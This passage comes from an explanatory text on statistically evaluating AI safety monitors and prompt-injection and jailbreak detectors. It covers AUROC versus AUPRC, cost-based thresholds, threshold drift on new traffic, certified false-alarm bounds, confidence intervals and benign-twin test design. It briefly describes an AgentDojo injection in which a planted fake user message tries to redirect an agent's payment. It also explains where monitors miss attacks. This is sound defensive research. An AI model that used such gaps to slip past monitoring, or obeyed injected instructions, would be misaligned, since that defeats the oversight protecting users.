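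Precision also depends on which harmless sessions the test includes. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of the ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of the hard negatives. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision is 0.117 against ordinary sessions alone and 0.039 against hard negatives alone. Replacing the ordinary sessions with hard negatives lowers precision as much as reducing the attack rate from 2% to about 0.6% would. Abbasi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the mix of harmless cases with every precision figure.

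AlignmentCheck's results also depend on the benchmark. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged only 3.8% of the harmless sessions in AgentDojo, a benchmark of recorded agent runs. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.320 on AgentDojo, compared with 0.054 on AgentDrift. The AgentDojo estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.203 to 0.591.

These figures don't predict the precision of a deployed system, because AgentDrift is synthetic, the attacker did not adapt to the detectors, and a stricter threshold would give the logistic regression fewer but more reliable alerts. At a 2% attack rate, its precision averaged over all thresholds, with each TPR weighted equally, is 0.232. This average is the area under the precision-recall curve, which many researchers recommend in place of AUROC when harm is rare.

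### The precision-recall curve

A precision-recall curve plots precision against the TPR, or recall. The usual estimate of the area under this curve (AUPRC) is the average of the precisions at each harmful case's score. In the fifteen-case example, precision is 1 at the four highest harmful scores and 5/9 at the fifth, so the area is 0.91. If we replace each harmless case with a hundred copies, the last precision falls to 5/405 and the area to 0.80, while AUROC stays at 0.92. The chance level also falls, because a detector with random scores has an AUPRC roughly equal to the prevalence.

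The usual argument for AUPRC is that AUROC looks too good when negatives are plentiful, because thousands of extra false alarms hardly change the FPR. Richardson and colleagues trace this argument to a remark in a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich. A later paper by Saito and Rehmsmeier added an example of two classifiers with indistinguishable AUROCs, although one was much better among the highest-scoring cases. The advice to prefer AUPRC is still common. *VAE-Inf* (2026), for instance, calls AUROC potentially misleading under severe imbalance and AUPRC more informative.

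The premise about false alarms is correct. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) states it more carefully, saying that AUROC favours neither class but does not reflect absolute error counts. This does not settle whether AUPRC is better for choosing between detectors.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, answered it by writing both areas in the same form. AUROC is 1 minus the average of FPR(*q*), the FPR at a TPR of *q*. For AUPRC, let *F*(*q*) be the share of all cases, harmful and harmless, that the detector flags at that TPR. One minus the precision is then (1 − π) · FPR(*q*)/*F*(*q*), and averaging over *q* gives

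$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\int_0^1 \frac{\text{FPR}(q)}{F(q)}\,dq$$

Unlike AUROC, AUPRC divides the FPR at each threshold by the share of cases flagged at that threshold. The detector flags few cases at high thresholds, so AUPRC gives more weight to false positives with high scores.

When harm is rare, a detector's AUROC can be much higher than its AUPRC. Suppose a test set has two harmful and 1,000 harmless cases. The detector ranks one harmful case below one harmless case and the other below 100 harmless cases. It misorders 101 of the 2,000 harmful-harmless pairs, so its AUROC is 0.9495. Its AUPRC is the average of the precision at each harmful case (1/2 and 2/102), which is 0.2598.

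| Change to the ranking | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9495 | 0.2598 |
| First harmful case moves up one place | 0.9500 | 0.5098 |
| Second harmful case moves up one place | 0.9500 | 0.2599 |

Each change corrects one pair, so AUROC rises by the same amount each time. AUPRC nearly doubles after the first change and barely moves after the second. McDermott and colleagues proved that correcting a neighbouring pair always raises AUPRC more when the pair has higher scores.

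Even when harm is equally rare, the better weighting depends on how a team will use the detector. An analyst who reviews just the most suspicious session each day benefits only from the first change, while a team that has to catch both attacks benefits only from the second.

The narrow and wide detectors from the comparison of three detectors both have an AUROC of 0.95, but which one has higher precision depends on the operating point. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the wide detector has a precision of 7.0% at 1% FPR, compared with 1.6% for the narrow one. At 95% TPR, the narrow detector has higher precision, at 0.6% compared with 0.3%. The wide detector would rank higher by AUPRC, but it is the wrong choice for a team that needs to catch 95% of attacks.

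McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing models before anyone knows how they will be used, and for applications where misses are especially harmful. They recommend AUPRC where false positives are the more serious error and only the top cases get attention, as when chemists choose a few molecules for expensive experiments. AUROC only partly suits applications where misses are especially harmful, because it gives no extra weight to low-scoring attacks. The FPR at a high TPR more directly measures how hard those attacks are to catch.

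Their paper also identifies a fairness problem: when two groups have very different rates of harm, the correction that raises AUPRC most tends to be in the group where harm is more common. In one simulation with harm rates of 5% and 1%, selecting for AUPRC improved the ranking in the first group and worsened it in the second. On four real datasets the effect was mild, and the results were mixed where the groups had similar rates. The formal proof also assumes that scores in the lower-rate group match the true probabilities exactly. Still, a company that chose a detector by AUPRC could favour traffic where attacks are most common and neglect rare attacks elsewhere.

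A search of more than 1.5 million papers found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better under imbalance. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that did not make the claim.

Richardson and colleagues reached a similar view independently. In their simulations, one point on the ROC curve corresponds to a precision of 0.87 when 10% of cases are positive and 0.39 when 1% are. They argue that AUROC doesn't conceal this difference, because the formula gives the precision from the TPR, the FPR and the prevalence. For examples like Saito and Rehmsmeier's, they suggest a partial AUROC over low FPRs, which separates the two classifiers and doesn't change with prevalence.

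Later papers differ on which metric to report. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, see no grounds for calling AUROC misleading when the event is rare. They object that AUPRC has no clear interpretation and ignores true negatives, but they also say that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful. Abbasi and colleagues cite McDermott's analysis and report both AUROC and AUPRC. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both because its goal is the highest recall achievable while the share of false alerts stays below a set limit, and neither metric measures that.

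Switching to AUPRC can also fail in practice for safety detectors, because AUPRC depends on the share of attacks in the test set. If half the test cases are attacks, it describes precision at a prevalence of 50%, however rare attacks are in real use. Richardson and colleagues found that subtracting or dividing by the chance level does not correct for this. Abbasi and colleagues instead recalculated precision at every threshold for a stated attack rate, keeping every attack in the test pool and changing only the weights. The AUPRC of their logistic regression is 0.523 at a 10% attack rate and 0.156 at 1%. An earlier version of their study discarded attacks to reach the 2% rate, which made the confidence interval about two and a half times as wide.

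### How costs select an operating point

Precision does not say whether a detector is worth running, because 11 false alerts per true one may be a bargain or a disaster. That depends on what a false alarm costs compared with a miss. If a miss costs $C_{\text{miss}}$ and a false alarm costs $C_{\text{false}}$, the expected cost per case is

$$\pi\,(1-\text{TPR})\,C_{\text{miss}} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}\;C_{\text{false}}$$

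This is the loss from Hand's argument with actual costs in place of fractions. The best operating point minimizes this loss.

Suppose a detector with an AUROC of 0.99, whose scores follow the equal-spread normal model, screens a million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful. Each missed attack costs $100. In one design, flagged prompts go to a second, more accurate check, which costs one cent per prompt and which we assume for now makes no mistakes. In the other, the detector blocks flagged prompts, and each harmless prompt it blocks costs $1. The prices are invented.

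| TPR | FPR | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost with second check | Total cost with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.72% | 200 | 7,200 | $20,100 | $27,200 |
| 90% | 2.23% | 100 | 22,300 | $10,200 | $32,300 |
| 95% | 5.00% | 50 | 49,900 | $5,500 | $54,900 |
| 99% | 16.76% | 10 | 167,500 | $2,700 | $168,500 |

With the cheap second check, the best of these operating points is 99% TPR, even though only 0.6% of the flags are correct. With blocking, the best is 80% TPR, where about 10% of the flags are correct. Blocking at 99% TPR would cost more than running no detector, which would cost $100,000 for 1,000 misses.

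Raising the TPR from 80% to 90% catches 100 more attacks and adds about 15,100 false alarms, or 151 per extra attack. This is not worthwhile when a flag blocks the user, because a miss counts as much as 100 wrongful blocks. When a flag triggers a second check instead, a miss counts as much as 10,000 checks, so the increase is easily worthwhile. In that design, even going from 95% to 99% is worthwhile, at about 2,900 false alarms per extra attack.

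Prevalence changes which operating point is best, although the ROC curve stays the same. If 1% of the prompts were harmful, going from 80% to 90% TPR would add only 15 false alarms per extra attack caught, and going from 90% to 95% would add 55. Both steps would be worthwhile even if flagged prompts were blocked outright, and 95% TPR would be the best of the four points.

Van Calster and colleagues object to fixed sensitivity targets for this reason. A rule such as "find at least 90% of the cancers" can imply very different trade-offs depending on the prevalence and the FPR. They would instead choose the threshold by weighing the harm of a missed case against the harm of a false alarm. Surgeons deciding how extensively to operate on an ovarian tumour, for example, often use a 10% probability of cancer, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each necessary one. Clinicians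 from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, so even people who know the stakes well may disagree about how to weigh those harms. The FPR at 95% TPR is still a fair way to compare detectors if 95% is close to the TPR at which a team would run them.

A real second check makes mistakes. Suppose it upholds 1% of the false alarms and clears 5% of the attacks, and that an upheld flag leads to a block. At 99% TPR, the checks cost about $1,700, the wrongful blocks another $1,700, and the misses from both stages almost $6,000. The total of about $9,300 is still roughly a third of the lowest blocking cost in the table. But the 1% has to be measured on harmless prompts that the first detector flagged, which are likely to be harder than average. A judge's FPR on ordinary traffic could greatly understate this rate.

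The formula also gives the thousandth false alarm the same weight as the first. That is reasonable when an automated check reviews the alarms but doubtful when a person does. According to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, security teams face a dilemma because responding to every alert is expensive when most are false, while ignoring alerts makes the detector useless. An analyst who sees 170 false alarms for each real attack, as at the 99% point, may stop reading alerts carefully and miss some of the attacks that the detector caught.

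## Thresholds on new data and sampling error

The precision and cost calculations assume that a detector will have the same TPR and FPR in use as on the test set. But new traffic may score differently from the test data, so that the same threshold flags a different share of it. Even if the traffic stays the same, a rate measured on a hundred cases can be far from the true rate.

### Where the threshold came from

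To report an FPR at 95% TPR, researchers usually pick the threshold on the test set. A team running a detector can't do this because incoming prompts are unlabelled. It has to use a carried-over threshold, which it chooses on one dataset and applies unchanged to another. The FPR on the new data is the realised FPR, which may differ from the rate the team aimed for.

Picking a threshold on the test data makes a detector look better than it would on new data, because the threshold meets the target rate by construction. Liu (2026) compared fifteen detectors of malicious instructions in the data that AI agents read in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. Liu set each detector's threshold for a 1% FPR on the same harmless cases used for the evaluation, and notes that this favours the detectors because a real system needs its threshold in advance. This method is reasonable for comparing how well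 detectors separate two sets of cases, but the results don't predict how the detectors will perform on other data.

Liu also ran the detectors at their default thresholds on several kinds of harmless text. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails. At the same threshold, it flagged 30.1% of attack-free tool outputs (the records and messages that an agent's tools send back to it) in one agent benchmark and 66.9% in another. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its maximum score to a message confirming a password change.

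Format explains part of this. When Liu removed the field names from one set of tool outputs, PIGuard's FPR fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its TPR hardly changed (74.3% to 73.1%). A software update that changes how a tool formats its records could therefore change the realised FPR even if the detector and the users stay the same.

### Thresholds from curated prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues tested thresholds set on curated prompts, which are easier to get than real traffic. They set each detector's threshold for an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On other Dolly prompts, MTK's FPR stayed close to 5%. On ToxicChat, a set of real users' prompts, it ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the chat model.

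With only 200 prompts, about ten scores determine the threshold, so we should expect some deviation from 5%. The researchers calculated that chance alone could raise the realised FPR to about 9%, and most combinations of detector and model exceeded that. When they set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat, the realised FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold. The number of calibration prompts therefore doesn't explain the gap.

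Hidden attacks among the users' prompts don't seem to explain it either. On WildChat, another set of real prompts, the Dolly thresholds gave false-positive rates above the 5% target in 19 of 20 combinations, and removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

One cause affects only MTK and the linear probe, which both use other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text. New Dolly prompts therefore get low scores, and the threshold ends up too low for other traffic. There must be other causes, because GradSafe, which compares a prompt's gradients with those of known safe and unsafe prompts, doesn't use Dolly in this way, and its realised FPR on ToxicChat was still 30.4% with Mistral.

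On Llama-2, the source of the threshold changes both the FPR and the TPR. The FPRs are for ToxicChat prompts, and the TPRs are averages over the twelve jailbreak families.

| Detector | FPR, Dolly threshold | TPR, Dolly threshold | FPR, ToxicChat threshold | TPR, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 4.4% | 69.7% |
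| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

A paper that used only Dolly as its harmless data could accurately report that MTK catches 96.5% of jailbreaks at an FPR of about 5%. On ToxicChat, however, catching 96.5% means flagging almost a quarter of harmless prompts, and an FPR near 5% means catching 57% of jailbreaks. The choice of harmless data also changes which detector looks best, since MTK has the highest TPR with the Dolly threshold and the linear probe has the highest with the ToxicChat threshold.

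### How far scores have to move

A small shift in scores is enough to produce errors of this size. Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution and a team sets the threshold for a target FPR of α. If new harmless traffic has the same spread but scores δ standard deviations higher, the realised FPR is

$$\text{realised FPR} = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) + \delta\right)$$

| Target FPR | Shift of 0.25 | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 |
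|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.2% | 12.6% | 25.9% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.23% | 0.48% | 1.8% |

In this model, MTK's realised FPRs of 11.6% to 27.2% correspond to shifts of about 0.45 to 1.04 standard deviations. The same shift increases the FPR by a larger factor when the target FPR is lower. A shift of one standard deviation multiplies a 5% FPR by about 5 and a 0.1% FPR by about 18, and the number of false alarms would rise by the same factor.

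Real users' prompts also differ from one service to another. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set the thresholds of seven detectors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations. In the normal model, that is a shift of about 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations. Karne had filtered both sets in the same way, but 79% of the LMSYS prompts were in English, compared with 46% of the WildChat prompts, and 28% of the LMSYS prompts contained markers in place of personal details.

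The thresholds that gave a 1% FPR on LMSYS flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat, and the detectors missed more harmful requests with them. Karne's test included 344 harmful requests that the model Gemma-4-31B refuses when they are worded bluntly but answers when they are worded more softly. The classifier Qwen3Guard missed 245 of them (71%) with its WildChat threshold and 330 (96%) with its LMSYS threshold. Both thresholds were "set at 1% FPR", so a reader given only that description couldn't know which miss rate to expect.

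The detector gpt-oss-safeguard gave different verdicts from run to run even on the same prompts. It is a language model that reasons about a written policy before judging a prompt, and its scores are often so close to 1 that its 1% threshold lies within a hundred-millionth of 1. Numerical noise therefore changes some verdicts. Between 17% and 25% of requests changed verdict between runs, so Karne used the majority verdict from three runs.

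### A perfect ranking with a useless threshold

If every score in a new dataset rises by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, but more cases of both classes exceed a threshold set on earlier data. If the rise is large enough, a detector can flag every case even though it ranks them all correctly.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. Emergent misalignment happens when fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. At regular checkpoints during fine-tuning, their monitor measures how far the model's activations have moved along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty and harmlessness. It uses these measurements to predict the share of misaligned answers the model would give. A checkpoint counts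 as dangerous if the measured share is above 6%, and the monitor flags it if the predicted share is above that same threshold.

The researchers fitted the monitor on four fine-tuning datasets and then tested it on new runs that used advice about extreme sports, some of it dangerous and some safe. One version uses ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small. On Mistral, this version had an AUROC of 1.000, meaning that all 33 dangerous checkpoints scored higher than all 45 safe ones. But every prediction was above 6%, so the monitor flagged all 78 checkpoints and had an FPR of 100%. On Qwen, its AUROC was 0.993, but it flagged no checkpoints and so missed all eight dangerous ones.

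Some threshold would have separated the Mistral checkpoints perfectly, but the team would have needed labels from the new runs to find it. The main version of the monitor uses a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It did much better on the same test across all four models, missing 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints with an FPR of 0.9%. The failure therefore came from how the ridge version turned activations into a predicted share, not from a lack of information in them.

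Nghiem and colleagues fitted the random forest on runs that used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. On runs that updated all the weights, its AUROC was 0.931, but it missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints, with no false alarms. A threshold picked afterwards on the new labels would have missed only 8.9%, with an FPR of 2.6%. Reporting that result would have understated the miss rate by more than half.

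### What a certified threshold guarantees

A team can protect against an unlucky calibration sample by choosing a stricter threshold than the data seem to require. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) takes a method of this kind from earlier work in statistics and tests it on monitors of language models and agents.

Suppose a team uses the highest of *m* harmless calibration scores as its threshold and flags only cases that score above it. The true FPR exceeds α only if all *m* scores fell below the top share α of the harmless distribution. If the scores are independent, the probability of this is (1 − α)^*m*. With 59 scores and an α of 5%, that is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, so the team can be 95% confident that the true FPR is at most 5%. With 58 scores, the probability is slightly above 5%, so even using the highest score as the threshold doesn't give 95% confidence.

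Larger samples allow a less extreme threshold. If the threshold is the *r*-th highest of the *m* scores and no scores tie, the true FPR follows a Beta(*r*, *m* − *r* + 1) distribution. Gao takes the largest *r* for which the 95th percentile of this distribution is within the false-alarm budget. Ties only make the guarantee more conservative, because the detector doesn't flag a score equal to the threshold.

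The guarantee holds only if the calibration cases are independent, the new cases come from the same distribution, and the team has fixed the scoring method beforehand. It covers the average FPR over all harmless traffic but not the TPR, and the FPR for one group of users or one type of task can still be higher than the average.

Gao applied the method to four prediction tasks: recognising high-stakes prompts, predicting whether a model would refuse a request, spotting hijacked agents in AgentDojo and predicting failures of web agents. The table shows the realised rates of monitors that combine a model's activations with features of the visible text.

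| Task | Negative calibration cases | AUROC | FPR and TPR, 5% budget | FPR and TPR, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes prompts | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7% and 64.2% | 2.3% and 74.2% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4% and 71.9% | 9.1% and 78.2% |
| Hijacked agents | 100 | 0.799 | 0% and 2.6% | 20.0% and 57.9% |
| Web agent failures | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

The monitor of high-stakes prompts catches only 64.2% of them at the 5% FPR budget, despite its AUROC of 0.957. Most of this gap comes from a conservative threshold. With only 69 negative calibration cases, the method has to set the threshold at their highest score, which gives an average true FPR of 1/70, or 1.4%. The realised FPR on the test set was even lower, at 0.7%. For an AUROC of 0.957, the equal-spread normal model predicts a TPR of 78% at an FPR of 5% but only 48% at 0.7%, so the monitor did better than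 the model predicts at its realised FPR. More negative calibration cases would allow a lower threshold. With 10,000, the average FPR at a certified 5% threshold would be about 4.6%.

Without this caution, a threshold can easily exceed the FPR budget. In the refusal task, a monitor that used only activations had a realised FPR of 11.4% when its threshold was simply set to flag 10% of the calibration cases. The certified threshold lowered the FPR to 8.7% and the TPR from 81.3% to 77.8%.

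The guarantee did not apply to the results for hijacked agents. Each case had up to ten recorded attempts, and a case counted as a false alarm if at least one safe attempt scored above the threshold. At the 10% budget, the activation-only monitor raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. Gao calculated that this many would occur only 0.17% of the time if calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, and concluded that the distributions differed. AgentDojo pairs each user task with several attacks, so cases that share a task may not be independent, and the true probability may be higher. Either way, a condition of the guarantee failed. The calibration and test data used different user tasks, as they would if a company's customers started using its agent for something new.

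The web-agent task had only 23 negative cases, and certifying even a 10% budget requires 29. Gao therefore set the threshold to infinity, so the monitor flagged nothing. Its FPR was 0, but Gao doesn't count this as a success.

### The standard error of each metric

Both metrics would differ on another test set of the same size, even if the traffic stayed the same. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies between such test sets.

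For the FPR at a fixed TPR, the error has two sources. Let *f* be the true FPR, *q* the required TPR, *t* the threshold that gives them, *n* the number of harmless cases and *m* the number of harmful ones. If $g_0(t)$ and $g_1(t)$ are the densities of harmless and harmful scores at the threshold, then for large samples

$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \frac{f(1-f)}{n} + \left(\frac{g_0(t)}{g_1(t)}\right)^2 \frac{q(1-q)}{m}$$

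The first term is the usual error of a proportion, because the harmless test cases are only a sample. The second arises because the harmful test cases determine the threshold, and a different sample of them would give a different threshold. The ratio of densities is how many percentage points the FPR rises when the TPR rises by one point.

If scores in the harmful and harmless classes follow normal distributions with equal spread and the AUROC is 0.95, the true FPR at 95% TPR is 24.8%. With 100 cases in each class, the harmless sample contributes a standard error of √(0.248 × 0.752/100), or 4.3 percentage points, to the estimated FPR. The threshold is set on the harmful sample, where the TPR has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05/100), or 2.2 points. Near this threshold the FPR changes by about 3.07 points for each point of TPR, so the threshold contributes 6.7 points. The combined standard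 error is √(4.3² + 6.7²), or about 8 points, and a 95% interval would run from about 9% to 40%.

The AUROC of the same detector on the same cases has a standard error of about 0.014. The Hanley–McNeil formula, a common shortcut that assumes a different score distribution, gives 0.016. AUROC is more stable than the FPR at 95% TPR because every case contributes to it, whereas the FPR depends on the exact scores of a few low-scoring attacks.

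Comparing the FPR's error of 0.08 directly with AUROC's 0.014 exaggerates the difference, because the FPR also changes more when a detector improves. In the normal model, a small increase in the separation between the classes changes the FPR at 95% TPR about 4.3 times as much as it changes AUROC. After adjusting for this, the FPR's error is only about 1.3 times as large as AUROC's. A researcher would therefore need about 1.7 times as many cases to detect a small improvement through the FPR as through AUROC.

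This assumes normal scores with equal spread, and the error can be much larger for other detectors. The narrow and wide detectors from the earlier comparison also have an AUROC of 0.95. With 100 cases per class, however, the standard error of the FPR at 95% TPR is 4 percentage points for the narrow detector and 16 for the wide one. The wide detector's low-scoring attacks are spread thinly, so its threshold varies widely between samples.

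The formula also shows that collecting more attacks helps more than collecting more harmless cases. Increasing the number of harmless cases from 100 to 10,000 reduces the even detector's error only from 8.0 to 6.7 points, because the threshold still depends on 100 attacks. Increasing the number of attacks to 10,000 instead reduces the error to 4.4 points. Many test sets nonetheless contain more harmless cases than attacks, because harmless cases are usually much easier to collect.

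For the TPR at a fixed FPR, the harmless cases determine the threshold and the TPR is measured on the attacks. The even detector has a TPR of 50% at 1% FPR, with a standard error of about 7 points on a test set of 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless cases. The error is larger where the ROC curve is steep. For the jailbreak family that MTK mostly missed on Llama-2, the TPR rose by about 40 points for each extra point of FPR. A threshold set for a 5% FPR on 1,000 prompts has a typical FPR error of 0.7 points, which would change the TPR for that family by about 28 points.

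### Intervals for AUROC

The DeLong method estimates AUROC's standard error from the scores without assuming how they are distributed. For each harmful case, it computes the share of harmless cases with lower scores, and for each harmless case, the share of harmful cases with higher scores. It then divides the variance of each set of shares by the number of cases in that class, adds the two results, and takes the square root.

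In the fifteen-case example, four harmful cases outscore all ten harmless ones and the disguised attack outscores six, so the shares of harmless cases outscored are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.6. Their variance is 0.032, and dividing it by 5 gives 0.0064. For each harmless case, the share is the fraction of harmful cases that outscore it, which is 0.8 for the four that outscore the disguised attack and 1 for the other six. The variance of these shares is 0.0107, and dividing it by 10 gives 0.0011. The two results add up to 0.0075, so the standard error of the AUROC is √0.0075, or about 0.086.

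The interval two standard errors either side of 0.92 runs from 0.75 to 1.09, but AUROC cannot exceed 1. Many analysts avoid this problem by calculating the interval for log(AUROC/(1 − AUROC)) and converting it back, which gives 0.54 to 0.99 here. With only five attacks, analysts can hardly distinguish a weak detector from an excellent one.

The DeLong method can also compare two detectors on the same cases. The same cases tend to be hard for both, and the method accounts for this, so the difference between their AUROCs is often more certain than either AUROC alone. The method fails when the AUROC is exactly 1, because every share is then 1 and the estimated error is zero. This would happen for the ridge monitor on Mistral, but a perfect score on 78 checkpoints doesn't prove that the next one will be ranked correctly.

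### Resampling the threshold as well

The formula for the FPR at a fixed TPR needs the density of attacks at the threshold, which is hard to estimate from a few cases. The bootstrap avoids this by drawing new samples from the test set:

1. Draw *m* harmful and *n* harmless cases at random from the test set, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Pick the threshold again, so that it catches 95% of the harmful cases in the draw.
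3. Calculate the FPR on the harmless cases in the draw.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Skipping step 2 and keeping the original threshold would leave the second source of error out of the estimate. In the example with 100 cases per class, the estimated standard error would fall from 8.0 to 4.3 points, and the interval would be only about half as wide as it should be. Keeping the threshold fixed is correct for measuring how a particular carried-over threshold performs.

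In the fifteen-case example, a draw of five harmful cases leaves out the disguised attack with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. The threshold is then at least 0.80 and the FPR is 0. In the other draws, the threshold is 0.35 and the FPR is around 0.40. The 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.70, so five attacks are too few to determine this metric.

The bootstrap also has to resample independent units. Nghiem and colleagues resampled whole fine-tuning runs because their 468 main test checkpoints came from only 36 runs, and checkpoints from the same run resemble each other. One of the simpler monitors, which tracks a single "evil persona" direction in the activations, flagged 64 of 251 safe checkpoints, a false-positive rate of 25.5%. Resampling whole runs gave an interval of 11.8% to 42.0%, whereas treating the checkpoints as independent would give about 20% to 31%.

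### Exact intervals and the rule of three

If there are no false alarms, the bootstrap gives an interval of zero width, because every draw also has an FPR of 0. For a threshold fixed in advance, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval avoids this problem. Its upper limit is the FPR at which the observed number of false alarms or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the FPR at which that number or more would occur only 2.5% of the time.

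Gao reports such intervals for the hijacked agents. With no false alarms in 75 cases, the true FPR could be as high as 4.8%, and with 14 false alarms it could be anywhere from 10.6% to 29.3%. The monitor that caught 2 of 38 hijacked cases could have a true TPR between 0.6% and 17.8%. These intervals don't apply to an FPR at a threshold picked on the same test set, because they leave out the error in the threshold.

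With no false alarms, there is a simple shortcut. If the true FPR is *p*, the chance of no false alarms in *n* independent harmless cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a team that sees no false alarms in *n* harmless cases can be 95% confident that the FPR is below 3/*n*. (The limit of 4.8% for 75 cases is higher than 3/75 because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% on each side.) Showing that an FPR is below 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 harmless cases with no false alarms. Tehabsim and colleagues measured FPRs on 500 ToxicChat prompts, so they could show at best that a rate is below 0.6%.

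A good detector can easily fail this test. If its true FPR is 0.05%, half the permitted rate, it produces 1.5 false alarms on average in 3,000 cases and has only a 22% chance of producing none. A team can make a good detector more likely to pass by using a larger sample and deciding in advance to allow a few false alarms.

| False alarms allowed | Harmless cases needed to show FPR below 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true FPR is 0.05% | Chance of passing if the true FPR is 0.02% |
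|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 4,800 | 31% | 75% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% | 87% |
| 3 | 7,800 | 45% | 93% |

The number of harmless cases needed to show that a detector's FPR is low enough grows quickly as harm becomes rarer. If one case in 1,000 is harmful and the TPR is 90%, the FPR must be at most 0.09% for at least half of all alerts to be true. Showing this takes about 3,300 harmless cases without a false alarm. If one case in 10,000 is harmful, the FPR must be at most 0.009%, and showing this takes about 33,000. The cases also have to come from the traffic that the detector will screen. Testing it on Dolly prompts, however many, cannot establish its FPR on ToxicChat.

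## How benign twins change the ranking test

A larger test set makes an AUROC estimate more precise, but it doesn't show what the detector used to separate the two classes. If most harmful examples are long and most harmless ones are short, a detector that measures only length will get a high AUROC. Length is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but isn't what makes an example harmful. The string "2026" may have been a shortcut for the full-text classifier in Abbasi and colleagues' study.

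Testing on new examples from the same source doesn't expose a shortcut, because the new examples contain it too. Benign twins remove the shortcut by making the two classes alike in the feature it relies on. If every harmful example has a harmless partner of the same length, a detector that measures only length has an AUROC of 0.5.

### How researchers build twins

The usual way to write a benign twin for a single prompt is to keep the topic and change the requested action. For example, the twin of a request for help getting into a neighbour's Wi-Fi network could be a request for help getting back into one's own router after losing the password. Both are about networks and passwords, so a detector that reacts to the topic gives them similar scores.

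For AI agents, researchers can compare the same moment of a run with and without the attack. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) does this with AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent runs. In one task, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the agent opens the file. In the attacked run, the file contains a fake message from the user requesting a transfer to the attacker's account. In the clean twin, the agent opens the same file at the same point, but the file contains only the bill. To check the match, the researchers replayed clean runs on four models with the injected text added. This reproduced the attacked prompt exactly in 85% to 89% of pairs.

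The attack in this example has opening and closing markers and the user's signature, and the clean twin has none of these. Kale and Vishwanath therefore built another kind of twin, the look-alike, which keeps the markers and signature but replaces the request with a notice that a planning review has moved to Friday.

Each kind of twin rules out some shortcuts and leaves others:

| Twin | What it shares with the harmful example | What a detector could still use |
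|---|---|---|
| Same topic, different action | Subject and much of the vocabulary | Length, tone, typical phrasing |
| Same moment, no injected text | Task, position in the run, earlier messages | Extra length, formatting |
| Same formatting, harmless content | Task, position, formatting, approximate length | Any instruction, harmful or not |

To test for the last of these shortcuts, Kale and Vishwanath also replaced the injection with a harmless instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

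Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets in 2020 to test language understanding, before the idea was used in safety. A dataset's creators made small edits to its test examples that usually changed the correct answer, such as rewording a favourable film review to make it unfavourable. A model that had learned the dataset's quirks would often still give the original answer to the edited text.

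XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, applied a similar design to refusals. It was built to find language models that refuse harmless requests because of alarming words. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. There are too few unsafe prompts to give each safe prompt its own partner, but XSTest can still measure false alarms on look-alikes.

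### A test that seven numbers can pass

Kale and Vishwanath studied probes that read an agent's activations and flag tool outputs containing injected instructions. The usual test compares the moments just after the agent reads an injection with all other moments in the same attacked runs. But AgentDojo places injections at predictable points, and the injected text usually makes the tool output longer.

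To see how much this matters, the researchers trained a logistic regression on seven numbers, none of which describes what the text says. Four describe the position in the conversation: the step number, the number of messages so far, the number of tool outputs so far, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool output, and all tool outputs combined.

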